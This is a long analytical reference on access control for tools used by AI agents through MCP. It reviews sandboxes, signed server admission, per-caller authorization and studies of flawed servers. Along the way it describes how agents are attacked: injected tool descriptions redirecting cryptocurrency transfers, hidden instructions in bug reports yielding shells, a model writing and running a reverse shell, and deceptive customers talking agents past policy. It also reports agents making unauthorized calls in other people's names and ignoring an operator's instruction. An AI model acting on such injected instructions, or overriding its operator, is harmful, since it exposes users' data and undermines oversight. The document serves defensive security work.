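Whoever controls the program that performs a check can disable the check. Any defence therefore has to treat some component as trusted, and the host is a convenient choice because it handles calls to all the user's servers and can prompt the user for input.

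The honest component could be the host, but it could also be a sandbox around each server, a gateway between host and servers, or the tool server itself. A check should run where the party it restrains cannot alter it. The host can therefore run a check that protects a user from tools, because a well-confined tool server has no control over the host. But a check that protects a company's salary records from its employees has to run outside the host, because an employee can replace the host with a short script.

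### A permission list for each server

AgentBound, the sandbox from Bühler and colleagues, follows that rule. A server starts with no permissions. Its manifest lists only general kinds of access, such as reading files, and the user approves the details, such as the specific folder or web address.

Few developers have written such lists, so Bühler and colleagues built an agent that drafts them from a server's source code. They ran it on 296 of the most popular MCP servers. According to the drafts, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, so many could do real damage without a sandbox.

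Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the drafts were accurate, but this figure is based on only 21 of the 296 servers. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, who accepted 17 and rejected 4. Another 4 drafts were still under discussion, and 71 got no reply. Developers who answer may also differ from those who don't.

The agent did less well in a second check, which compared whole lists. Two of the researchers wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, and the agent's draft matched theirs exactly for 28. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the draft. A missing permission would stop part of the server from working until someone corrected the list, but it wouldn't expose anything.

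The sandbox causes little delay. It added 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux, plus roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds when a server started.

In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped those that contacted unlisted addresses or tried to read files outside their permissions. It failed against a time-zone server whose description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different wallet. A legitimate wallet server then made the transfer through a connection that its permissions allowed, and AgentBound cannot recognise a wrong wallet address. MCP-ITP automates this method of attack. AgentBound could stop Li and colleagues' example, in which the model overwrites the user's login key, if the legitimate file server had no access to the key's folder.

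AgentBound also can't stop attacks that exploit flaws in a server's own database queries, because the server needs access to its database to work. It depends on Docker, which runs the sandbox, and on the Linux kernel features Docker uses. An attacker who can break out of Docker can bypass the manifest.

### Checking a server before use

A host can also refuse to connect to a server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to decide this, and Metere's company, Enclawed, ships it in its own agent software. The server publishes a small signed document stating who it is and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before any call, the host checks that it recognises the signer, that the signer's key hasn't expired, and that the signer may approve that level of sensitivity. It then verifies the signature and checks that the level is high enough for the task. If the document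 names particular web addresses, the server must be at one of them.

Even when a server passes these checks, the model can use only the tools that the operator has listed for that server. If a hostile email causes the model to call `delete_everything` on a Gmail server whose list contains only tools for reading and drafting, the host rejects the call before sending anything over the network. In the strict version of Enclawed's software, the host also blocks servers that fail the first set of checks, while in the permissive version it logs a warning and may continue.

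Metere had a language model attack the design. The host rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names that the model generated to disguise permitted or forbidden names, and all 14,378 forged documents. This attack could only reveal coding mistakes, because the host compares tool names exactly and the model had no valid signing key, so a correct program would reject every attempt. A smaller set of hostile tests was more useful because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which didn't tie a signed document to particular web addresses.

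For now, the signed documents have little use outside Enclawed, because public servers don't publish them. Google's Gmail server, which prompted the design, has none, so Enclawed's software skips the document check for that server and relies instead on its own signed connector and the list of permitted tools.

By design, Metere also excludes both approved servers that misbehave within their permitted tools and mutually hostile users who share one host.

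### What signatures and sandboxes miss

A valid signature on a program proves who published it, but the publisher may still have hidden code in it. The main example in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) is a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents using an outside text-recognition service. The user gives the tool a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in a later call. The service is allowed to see invoices but not salaries. A hidden routine in the tool keeps a copy of the salary sheet and adds it to the request that sends the invoice to the service. The signature is valid, the destination is on the allowed list, and the user gets the correct text back.

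Aun and colleagues tried this on MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that uses operating-system kernel controls. With those controls on, it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial. The salary sheet got through in every trial under all seven configurations. Aun and colleagues don't call this a bug, since MCPGuard restricts where a program may send data, and its guarantees don't include tracking which data the program sends.

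They then ran 153 attacks against several kinds of protection. With signature checks alone, 74.5% of the runs leaked data. Adding a sandbox and labels that track the sensitivity of each tool's output reduced this to 33.3%. Starting a fresh process for every call, so that the tool couldn't keep anything from earlier calls, reduced it to 9.8%. Some of the remaining leaks came from tools that received two documents in the same call and mixed them.

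Their own method, germline execution, controls what data each running copy of a tool ever receives:

1. The tool starts in a clean process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, a separate program called the broker works out which documents each destination may see.
3. The broker makes one copy of the clean process for each group of destinations with the same rights, and gives that copy only the documents its group may see.
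4. The broker sends a request to a destination only if it came from that destination's copy.
5. The broker destroys the copies when they finish.

In the example, the copy that contacts the text-recognition service has never held the salary sheet, so the hidden routine has no salary data to leak. Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in the 153 runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran unmodified and gave the same results over 780 calls, except for the clock time that one tool reports.

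The zero covers only attacks that Aun and colleagues wrote themselves, and they counted a leak only when a marker they had planted reached a place it shouldn't. They also prove that the method prevents such leaks, but the proof assumes that the broker and kernel work correctly, that someone has labelled the documents properly, and that nobody leaks data through the timing of requests. The method doesn't address harmful commands sent to a permitted destination, so the redirected cryptocurrency transfer would still go through.

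Germline execution covers a gap left by AgentBound and Metere's checks, and an operator could combine all three. Even together, they wouldn't establish whether the person making a request has a right to the result. AgentBound grants permissions to a server regardless of who calls it, Metere assumes one person or organisation per host, and Aun and colleagues' prototype requires one user per deployment.

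### The entitlement condition

A tool doesn't always need to ask who is calling. This reference uses its own test for when it can do without, called the entitlement condition. It takes Hardy's observation about the compiler, that a program can lend its authority to someone who lacks it, and turns it into a comparison of sets. For a tool t and a caller c, let:

- **R(t)** be the callers that can reach t, meaning all those whose calls the server will carry out;
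- **P(t)** be everything t will do on request, with whatever credentials it holds;
- **E(c)** be everything c may do under the rules of whoever owns the data. A host acting for a person has that person's entitlements.

The tool may leave its callers unchecked only if

P(t) ⊆ E(c) for every c in R(t),

where ⊆ means "lies within". If this holds, a caller can only get the tool to do things the caller may do anyway. If it fails, there is at least one caller c and one action that belongs to P(t) but not to E(c). That caller can request the action, and a tool that doesn't check will perform it.

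Equivalently, P(t) must lie within the intersection of all the sets E(c), which contains only what every caller may do. Adding a caller can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it, so a tool that meets the condition can stop meeting it when someone new gains access, without any change to its code. One caller with few rights is enough to break the condition, even if most callers have broad rights. A caller that the server can't identify should count as having only the rights that everyone has. Adding a feature to the tool, or a permission to its credential, can only enlarge P(t), which can also break the condition.

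P(t) covers what the tool will actually do, which may be more than its description suggests. If a payroll tool accepts any database query, P(t) includes everything its service account can do in that database. A flaw like those Li and Gao found in 833 servers can enlarge P(t) in the same way.

The other mistake is to describe actions too loosely, leaving out where the data goes. A payroll clerk may be allowed to read salaries and to send email, but not to email salaries to a newspaper. If the sets contain only "read salaries" and "send email", the condition will appear to hold even for a tool that emails salaries to a newspaper.

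### Three tools worked through

The first tool manages notes on a laptop with one user, and the user's assistant connects to it through standard input and output:

P(notes) = {read notes, edit notes}

E(owner) = {read notes, edit notes, delete notes, read mail}

Only the owner's assistant can reach the tool, and P(notes) lies within E(owner), so the tool doesn't need to check its caller. A bug that let the tool open other files wouldn't break the condition, as long as the server ran under the owner's account and the owner was entitled to open those files. The bug would still be worth fixing, because a steered host could damage more files.

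Suppose the developer makes the same tool listen on a network port without requiring a password. A web page that connects to it becomes a caller but has no right to read or edit the notes. The condition then fails, even though the tool's functions haven't changed.

The second tool reads salary records through a service account. Amira and Ben are employees who may each see their own record, and Carla is the payroll clerk:

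P(payroll) = {read Amira's, read Ben's, read Carla's}

E(Amira) = {read Amira's}

E(Ben) = {read Ben's}

E(Carla) = {read Amira's, read Ben's, read Carla's}

If all three can reach the tool, the condition fails, because Amira can get Ben's and Carla's records. Reducing the service account's permissions wouldn't solve this. Amira and Ben have no permitted action in common, so even a tool that could read only one record would show it to someone who may not see it. The condition would hold if the company let only Carla reach the tool. Otherwise, the tool has to identify who is asking and limit each person to what they are permitted to do.

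The third tool belongs to a shop's public support agent, which anyone can talk to on the shop's website. Customer 1 and customer 2 have each placed an order, and a visitor hasn't:

P(support) = {search help pages, read order 1, read order 2}

E(customer 1) = {search help pages, read order 1}

E(customer 2) = {search help pages, read order 2}

E(visitor) = {search help pages}

The host here is the shop's own software, so the shop may have good reason to trust it, but the people using it are strangers, and an honest host will still pass on a stranger's request for order 2. The intersection contains only the help pages. The shop could split the tool in two, leave the help search open to everyone, and check the customer's identity before looking up an order.

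| Tool | P(t) | What every caller may do | Can it leave callers unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, owner's assistant only | Read and edit notes | Read, edit and delete notes, read mail | Yes |
| Notes, on an open port | Read and edit notes | Nothing | No |
| Payroll, all three people | Read three records | Nothing | No |
| Payroll, Carla only | Read three records | Read three records | Yes |
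| Support, one combined tool | Search help, read two orders | Search help | No |
| Support, help search only | Search help | Search help | Yes |

A tool with a "yes" in the last column can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. The notes tool passes, but a hostile web page could steer the owner's assistant into overwriting the notes. That call counts as the owner's because the assistant is acting with the owner's authority. Almost no useful tool would pass if everyone who writes text the model reads counted as a caller, so it is more practical to apply the condition only to callers in the narrower sense and to use separate defences against hostile text, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted tools.

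With a public agent, the same person can cause both problems. Errico and colleagues describe a support ticket in which a customer asks the agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouses and upload them to an outside address. If the agent takes requests directly from customers, its data-warehouse tool fails the entitlement condition even without such a ticket, because no customer may read those logs. Removing the tool from the public agent stops the attack whether or not the model would follow the instruction.

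## What happens when the user is not entitled to what the tool can do?

A company that gives its staff a shared agent usually has good reason to trust the host application, because its IT department chose it. But the staff have different access rights, and if the tools run on one powerful credential, some users can get things through the agent that they couldn't get directly.

### How a shared agent opens a locked file

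Suppose Ben, the employee from the payroll example, wants to see `salary-review.xlsx`, a file in the finance folder. The firm's chat application has a document assistant. The operator gave the assistant's tool server a service account, `docs-agent`, which can read all folders so that the assistant can answer questions from every department.

1. Ben tries to open the file in a browser. The file service looks up Ben's login, finds no permission for the finance folder and refuses.
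2. Ben asks the assistant to summarise the file. The host knows the message comes from Ben, who is signed in to the chat application.
3. The model proposes a call to `read_file` with the file's path, and the host sends it.
4. The tool server recognises the host's credential and accepts the call. Nothing in the call names Ben.
5. The tool server requests the file with its own credential. The file service looks up `docs-agent`, finds that it has permission and sends the file.
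6. The host adds the contents to the conversation, and the model writes Ben a summary.

The file service's log would look like this, where 200 is the HTTP code for success:

```
09:14  ben         GET /finance/salary-review.xlsx  403
09:16  docs-agent  GET /finance/salary-review.xlsx  200
```

The host knew that Ben was asking, but the file service never found out, and an auditor who reads this log later won't either.

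The second line of the log is the same in three different cases. Ben may be planning to leak the salaries. He may have asked an innocent question about pay rises, which led the model to search the folders and open the file without being asked to. Or someone else may be using his stolen password.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent of this kind that helps developers across a company. It runs on enterprise credentials that can reach proprietary source code and internal services, so a developer who has no access to a repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents. The agent also makes a stolen account more useful to an intruder, who can use it to reach whatever the agent can reach instead of only what that developer could.

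Goel describes this scenario but doesn't test it. The paper's experiment, 80 runs of a small agent built on GPT-5.1, covers four other risks, such as secrets left in the agent's environment. The reasoning holds without a test, because it follows from how service accounts work. Finding out how many companies run agents this way would take a survey, which Goel leaves to future work.

### Agents that run on their maker's credentials

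Some shared agents use the personal account of the employee who built them. Duffy (2026) described such a case on Microsoft's support forum. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, a system that companies use to track IT requests, and wanted colleagues to get ServiceNow data by asking an agent. The agent therefore had to use Duffy's access instead of theirs, which a setting called "maker-provided credentials" allowed.

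Nothing in the thread suggests bad intent. If Duffy's employer allowed all those colleagues to read the same records, the tool met the entitlement condition, but the setting doesn't check whether the employer allowed it.

Microsoft warns in its documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, that an agent using its maker's credentials may let users see or do things that only the maker's account permits. By default, makers can choose between their own credentials and each user's. If an administrator disables the use of makers' credentials, the agent asks each user to sign in and can do only what that user can. However, agents that run on a schedule or in the background then stop working, because no user is present to sign in.

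In a post on ten common mistakes in setting up agents, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that someone on the support team connects to a company database through an MCP tool. That person then turns off authentication because the agent is only for internal use. Microsoft suggests that such agents are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one, but the post gives no count and promotes Microsoft's own product for finding them.

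OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a similar choice. For each connected app, an agent can use the account of the person running it or a shared account. In Slack, it has to use shared accounts because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in. Shared credentials can therefore result from where people want to use the agent, as well as from a maker's carelessness.

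OpenAI warns that if a builder connects a personal account to an agent, other people may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". It recommends using a service account with only the access the agent needs, and restricting any agent that relies on a personal account to a trusted channel. Both measures help, but everyone in the channel still gets the same access.

Builders can also restrict particular calls, for example by allowing the agent to read only one document. These restrictions apply to the request and don't filter the results. If a builder blocks email searches for the word "confidential", a different search can still return a message that contains that word. Approval prompts don't help much either when the person approving is the one exceeding their rights.

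### Attacks by legitimate users

Ben only needed to ask a question. A more technically skilled user can look for flaws in the tools themselves, and some tools make this easy because they are designed to run the user's code.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on their authorized attempts in 2025 to break into two commercial agent products. One was a platform where customers could build and publish their own chatbots. The testers acted as an ordinary customer with legitimate access to the design pages. They excluded building a malicious chatbot, since any customer could do that, and looked for ways to gain more access than the platform was supposed to give.

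Two of the platform's tools could run code. The testers asked the model to write a program that opens a reverse shell, a connection from the platform's machine back to the attacker that lets the attacker type commands on that machine. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote it and ran it with one of these tools anyway. The other tool let customers define new tools in Python, and its debug interface ran the customer's code without involving the model.

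Both tools ran in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept data between sessions, so one customer might find files that another had left behind. Customers were entitled to run Python, but not to see the certificates, the internal addresses or each other's files.

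The other product was an assistant that fixed bugs in GitHub repositories. An attacker who could only post bug reports could hide instructions in one and wait for the repository's owner to tag it for the assistant. The testers used this method to get a shell on the assistant's machine, where they could reach stored copies of the repositories that used the assistant. The developers had reasoned that users who tag a report "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Even if tagging a report did give that consent for the owner's own repository, it couldn't give consent for repositories that belong to other people.

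Eykholt and colleagues conclude that access to tools should depend on who the user is, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data is. The two products show that such flaws can survive a company's internal reviews, but two are too few to estimate how common the flaws are.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such flaws on a much larger scale. It reverses the usual threat model for MCP by assuming that the server is honest and runs its published code, while the attacker is a remote user with no special privileges who can read that code and call the tools.

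Their program, SCAN-MCP, uses language models and conventional code analysis. It finds the code behind each tool, notes where a caller's input enters and where the code does something risky, and looks for a path between the two. The path can run through several tools on the same server. For example, one server has a tool that writes text to disk and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. A user can write a script containing `rm` with the first tool and run it with the second, which checks the command but not the script's contents.

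Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP couldn't locate the code for about 9,700 of the tools. It reported 27,123 possible flaws in the rest, 8,422 of which involved more than one tool. To check these reports, the researchers tried to reproduce all 150 from a random sample of 100 servers in an isolated environment. They confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. In those 19 cases, calling the last tool alone never had the harmful effect, so reviewing each tool by itself could miss the problem.

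The true number of flaws in the sample is higher than 124, since a scanner from Tencent found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP had missed. The reports for the other 10,021 servers are all unconfirmed. The sample is also a poor guide to very large servers, because those with at least 50 tools account for 31% of the multi-tool reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample.

Some of these flaws matter only on a shared server. Zha and colleagues analysed copies of the code, so they could tell what a tool will do but not who can reach it. A developer who runs the command tool on their own laptop gains nothing new by getting past the ban on `rm`, but on a server that fifty people share, getting past it lets each of them delete the others' files.

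The maintainers of one popular server also seem to have been unsure where to draw this line. Its tools control a web browser, and a sequence of calls could upload a private file from the server's machine to an attacker's website. The maintainers first called a report of this flaw out of scope, then fixed the flaw about two weeks later.

### Several people speaking to one agent

An operator could have the tool check every call against a list of what each user may do. This check requires the user's identity, which the model supplies in some designs.

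*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with voice agents that several people talk to at once, as in a car or at a restaurant table. The simulated people each have their own goals, knowledge and permissions, and they interrupt, talk among themselves and react to what the agent does. In 408 of the 800 cases, the agent has tools. It must name the person requesting each tool call, and the tool compares that name with a list of permissions, but nothing checks the name against the speaker's voice.

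A tool call counts as unauthorized if the person it names, or what it does, conflicts with what the speaker wanted and was allowed to do. Examples include making a call in someone else's name and doing more than the speaker is allowed to do. A call can be unauthorized even if nobody lies and no harm follows. Lin and colleagues tested four agents and found at least one unauthorized call in 21.81% to 71.81% of episodes, depending on the agent. ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 had the highest rate.

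In one episode, five people share a restaurant table. Avery may look up the reservation, Blake may split the bill by item, and Cameron may not use any tools. When Cameron asks how many people the booking is for, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live mistakes Cameron for Avery and looks up the reservation twice in Avery's name. The tool answers because Avery is on its list. The agent also tries to read the reservation for Blake. The tool correctly refuses, and the agent then wrongly concludes that Blake may not split the bill either.

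Telling a guest the size of their own party does no harm, but the same mistake with medical or salary records would be a breach. A test that checks only results can miss the mistake, because many of the episodes that contained it otherwise went well. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 met everyone's goals in 65.4% of all cases, but met them without making an unauthorized call in only 52.5% of all cases. For Seeduplex 3.0, the figures were 50.0% and 26.0%.

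These rates don't carry over to typed chat, because recognising speakers in a noisy group is harder than identifying someone who has signed in to a chat application. But any tool that accepts a user's name from the model has the same weakness. If Ben can persuade the model that Carla is typing, the tool will apply Carla's permissions. Taking the name from the sign-in record, and passing it on in a token that the model can't alter, would avoid this.

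### Telling the model to refuse

A simpler option is to instruct the agent to show salary data only to finance staff. Several research groups have tested how well agents follow such instructions when users pressure them not to.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested simulated customer-service agents that had a written policy and tools for changing a company's records. They first ran an airline agent without the policy and selected 20 requests on which it took a forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket whose terms didn't allow it. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o still took a forbidden action in 42.5% of attempts when the simulated customer simply asked, so the policy prevented more than half of the violations.

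It worked less well against a customer who planned the deception. Nakash and colleagues built an attacker that used the policy to work out which lies to tell and which facts to leave out. For instance, it might claim to have bought insurance that made the ticket refundable. This raised the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o to 70%. In a simulated shop where the agent only had to verify the customer's identity before sensitive actions, the same attacker succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o and 31.7% against the weakest model. The agents had a tool for this check, which may be one reason they did better.

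The researchers also tried to strengthen the instructions. Telling the model that the policy outranked the customer's messages helped little. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply worked best, but when the planning attacker had four attempts at the same request, it still succeeded at least once in more than 80% of cases. These models are now old, but any rule that holds only most of the time is still vulnerable to repeated attempts, and customers can usually start new conversations freely. If a trick has a 5% chance of working on each independent attempt, someone who tries twenty times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

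*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 100 scripts in which customers of ten kinds of service seek concessions they aren't due. Airline support was the easiest to manipulate. The models had no tools and wrote only one reply per script, so Zhang measured what an agent would agree to, which may differ from what it would do.

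*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tests an agent that works for a simulated online shop, with 33 tools and a policy that explicitly forbids what the attacker wants. The attacker is a simulated customer who can't see the policy. The customer has a plausible story and a list of tactics, such as urgency or a claim that another employee already approved the request, and adapts them to the agent's replies. In a harder version, the customer first makes an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation.

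The table shows the percentage of attacks in which each agent failed. The last two columns show results with a guard that checks calls before they change records. One guard applies fixed rules to the call and the shop's database, and the other is a second model that reads the policy and the conversation.

| Model | Policy only | Policy only, after an honest request | With rule-based guard | With model-based guard |
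|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% | 27% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% | 35% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 64% | 37% | 35% |

These figures overstate how often customers got something forbidden, because they also count agents that failed to complete a permitted request. When the customer runs out of tactics, it asks for a permitted alternative if there is one. The attacks are variations on only 17 situations in one kind of business. Even so, the policy explicitly prohibited every original request, and the best model failed more than a quarter of the time.

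Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect of the honest request to trust the agent builds up during the conversation. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, because attacks spread over more turns worked less often than attacks that followed an honest request. Repeating the whole policy just before the attack didn't help the two models they tried it on, which failed in 50.4% of cases without the reminder and 51.3% with it.

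The guards reduced failures by only eight or nine percentage points on average, partly because blocking a bad call doesn't make an agent complete a good one. The rule-based guard also has no access to the conversation, so it misses violations that are evident only there. The small reduction therefore may not mean that checks in code work no better than instructions.

Code can enforce some rules better than others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for testing agents by attacking them, lists both improper refunds and disclosure of another customer's data among the risks of service agents. A program can check whether an order belongs to a customer by looking it up in the shop's database. But whether the customer deserves an exception to the refund policy may depend on judgement, or on facts that nobody has recorded. In that case, instructions to the agent may be the best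 control available, perhaps with a person making the final decision.

Instructions also help with honest and careless users. If Ben asks a vague question about pay rises, an instruction not to open finance files for general questions will often keep the model from opening the salary review. Microsoft's post on agent mistakes covers missing instructions because an agent without them is more likely to act in ways nobody planned.

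But the model may also disregard its operator's instructions. In a run from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator told a support agent to try to retain a customer before giving a refund. The agent mistook this instruction for a prompt injection and ignored it. It then passed the $899 refund to the billing department because the amount exceeded its $500 limit. An operator who relies on such a limit needs to know whether a tool enforces it or the model is only following instructions, and the agent's reply doesn't show which was true here.

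An access check uses an identity established outside the conversation. It looks up that person's rights and returns the same result however often they ask or how good their story is. An instruction to the model affects only which calls the model is likely to propose. The service account can still read the salary file, and the tool will still fetch it for any call that arrives. The instruction also has no effect on calls that bypass the model, such as those Eykholt and colleagues made through the debug interface.

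## What happens when the tool cannot tell who is calling?

When Ben got the salary file through a shared agent, the host could at least identify him. A tool server can also receive calls from programs its operator never planned for, such as another agent on the office network or a script on the same machine. If the server can't distinguish those programs from its intended host, it will do for them whatever it does for the host.

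Huang and colleagues call this problem caller identity confusion. It arises when a server gets permission from one user, keeps it, and then uses it for calls from anyone. Suppose the invoice server runs on an office machine that other computers can connect to:

1. The bookkeeper's assistant calls `get_invoice` for the first time. The server opens the accounting service's login page, and the bookkeeper logs in.
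2. The accounting service issues an access token to the server, which saves it so that the bookkeeper won't have to log in again.
3. The next day, a program on another computer sends the server the same kind of call.
4. The server finds the saved token, fetches the invoice with it and returns the invoice to that program.

The other program never holds the token, so nobody has stolen a credential, and the accounting service receives only a valid request from the server. The attacker in this threat model has no login and doesn't control the server, but can call the server after a legitimate user has authorized it.

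Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the language model's position between the user and the server. In an ordinary web application, the user's browser identifies the user with every request. An agent's calls come from a model that another company often runs, and developers can't rely on it to identify the user. They can easily work around this by having the user log in once and saving the authorization, which also lets the agent work unattended. Huang and colleagues blame the way developers write servers rather than the MCP specification, which permits a server to reuse an authorization but doesn't specify whose calls it should cover.

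### No check, one saved check, or a check for each caller

Huang and colleagues describe three patterns in server code. For the invoice server, they would look roughly like this:

```python
# No check
def get_invoice(request):
    return accounting.fetch(request.customer, SERVER_KEY)

# One check, saved for everyone
def get_invoice(request):
    if saved.token is None:
        saved.token = ask_someone_to_log_in()
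    return accounting.fetch(request.customer, saved.token)

# A check for each caller
def get_invoice(request):
    caller = verify_identity(request)
    if caller not in tokens:
        tokens[caller] = ask_to_log_in(caller)
    return accounting.fetch(request.customer, tokens[caller])
```

A server that doesn't check who is calling acts for any program that reaches it. This is harmless if the tool meets the entitlement condition, as a public weather forecast tool does, but an invoice tool usually doesn't meet it.

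The version with one saved check is easier to misjudge because its `if` line looks like access control. After the first login, that line lets every caller through, because it checks only whether the server has permission to fetch invoices, not whether the caller does.

The last version keeps a separate token for each caller, so a new program has to log in and gets only its own user's access. Its safety depends on `verify_identity`, which must rely on something another program can't copy.

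Huang and colleagues found the unsafe patterns in published servers. One, `git-mcp`, passes its inputs to the version-control program Git without checking who sent them, and a crafted input can make Git run other commands with the server's permissions. Other servers let any caller move the mouse, type and take screenshots on the server's machine. A server for Slack and another for Amazon's cloud billing data each log in once at startup with powerful credentials and use them for every later call. Anyone who can reach the Slack server can read and post messages under its account.

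### How MCPAuthChecker finds unchecked calls

The researchers' program, MCPAuthChecker, examines each tool separately, in three stages. Searching a server's code for a login routine would not reveal the problem, because a server that checks the caller once and saves the result has one too.

1. It finds where calls begin. A program in the C language starts at a function named `main`, but MCP servers have no such fixed point, and developers register their tools in many ways. MCPAuthChecker uses CodeQL, software for running queries on source code, to recognise seven styles of registration and locate the code that each tool call triggers.
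2. It follows every chain of function calls from that point to sensitive operations, such as running commands, opening files, sending network requests or controlling devices. Along each path it looks for authorization checks and records whether they run at startup or on every call, and whether they depend on the caller.
3. If a path contains a check whose effect is unclear from the code, it starts the server and calls the tool. A call that succeeds without a login prompt or a refusal counts as evidence that the tool will run on permission the server already has.

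The live test is weaker than it sounds because a successful call can mean either that the server doesn't check who is calling or that the caller is the one who logged in. Telling these apart requires a call from a second caller. Huang and colleagues describe sending calls through a proxy but don't mention using a second caller.

### What the scan found

Huang and colleagues ran MCPAuthChecker on 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The projects came from two existing collections, one of them from *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Guo and colleagues gathered listings from six online marketplaces and discarded more than half as placeholders, copies or other low-value entries. Of the 8,060 servers that remained, 21.9% had not been updated in more than a year. The collection therefore covers published code,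 whether or not anyone runs it. About 85% of the projects Huang and colleagues scanned had 50 or fewer GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

MCPAuthChecker flagged 2,846 of the 6,137 servers, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues divide the results by category of software, and adding up the categories gives these totals:

| What the server's tools do | Servers | Share of the 5,400 classified |
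|---|---|---|
| Check authorization properly on every call | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| Make no check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| Check once and save the result | 242 | 4.5% |
| Check while running, but only partly or using state held in memory | 1,639 | 30.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one server can have tools with different faults.

Saving a single login for everyone, as in the invoice story, is the rarest pattern. The largest group is also the least clearly defined, since it covers checks that "may be inconsistently applied". The paper's abstract says most servers rely on persistent authorization, but even if every server in the last two rows did so, that would be only 1,881 of the 6,137.

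The table also affects another prominent result, Huang and colleagues' claim that servers for software developers are "particularly concerning" because 52% of them are insecure. That looks worse than the overall 46.4%, but the 52% excludes servers that MCPAuthChecker classified as neither secure nor vulnerable, while the 46.4% includes them. Excluding them from both figures gives an overall rate of 52.7%, slightly higher than the rate for developer servers. Developer servers may still deserve more attention because there are so many of them and they often combine several powerful functions, such as running commands and editing files.

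Popular projects did no better in the scan. MCPAuthChecker flagged 43 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars, about 65%. In a separate preliminary review of 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars, Huang and colleagues found 8 with authentication flaws that could let a remote attacker run commands on the server. The developers of two said others had already reported similar problems, one project had already fixed its flaw, and disclosure was still under way for the other five.

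The review's 9% and the scan's 65% may differ because the review counted only flaws with severe consequences, whereas the scan flags any tool that handles authorization badly. The gap suggests that most flagged servers would not give an attacker control of the machine.

### How accurate is the 46.4% figure?

Huang and colleagues tested their program on a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. It found 94.1% of the Python tools and all of the JavaScript and TypeScript tools. They report that 7.4% of what it identified as Python tools, and 8.0% of what it identified as JavaScript or TypeScript tools, were not tools. Their own Python counts imply a figure closer to 11%, since only about 302 of the 338 tools it identified were among the 321 real ones.

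The program detected 92.3% of authorization cases in Python and 90.1% in the other languages, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. It scored 94% and 96% on detecting what a tool can do, such as reading files, with false positive rates of 9% and 8%.

These are all error rates for intermediate steps. Huang and colleagues report no error rate for the final verdict that a server is vulnerable, so the number of false alarms among the 2,846 is unknown.

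Some errors would raise the total. If the program misses an authorization check, a protected tool looks unprotected, and the live test won't correct the mistake because it covers only tools in which the program has already found a check. The sample averaged about six tools per project, so a modest error rate per tool could affect a larger share of servers than of tools. Other errors would lower the total, since a vulnerable tool can look safe if the program reports a check that isn't there.

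The list of sensitive operations is another problem because it includes network requests, which even a public weather tool has to make. MCPAuthChecker does not establish whether every caller was already entitled to the result, so some of the 1,279 servers with no check may not need one.

### How many of these servers can outsiders reach?

Caller identity confusion requires a second caller, and many local servers don't have one. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that remote networks can't reach a server that the host runs as a subprocess. Another program under the same user's account might start its own copy of the server and use a token that the first copy saved to disk, but it could usually read the token file directly.

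Huang and colleagues accept that an attacker can exploit a server only if they can reach it, but their scan doesn't measure whether attackers can. To test local and remote servers the same way, they put them behind a proxy called `mcp-remote`, which made even subprocess servers callable in the laboratory. For ethical reasons, they tested no deployed systems. The share of the 2,846 flagged servers that outsiders could reach can't be worked out from their results. The 46.4% figure measures how often published code handles authorization badly, and the share of running servers that a stranger could exploit may be much lower.

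A local server that listens on a network port can still have other callers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects 24 MCP flaws from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Two of them let a web page reach such a server through DNS rebinding, and one was in the official TypeScript kit for building MCP programs. The kit's developers have since fixed it, but servers built with older versions may still be exposed.

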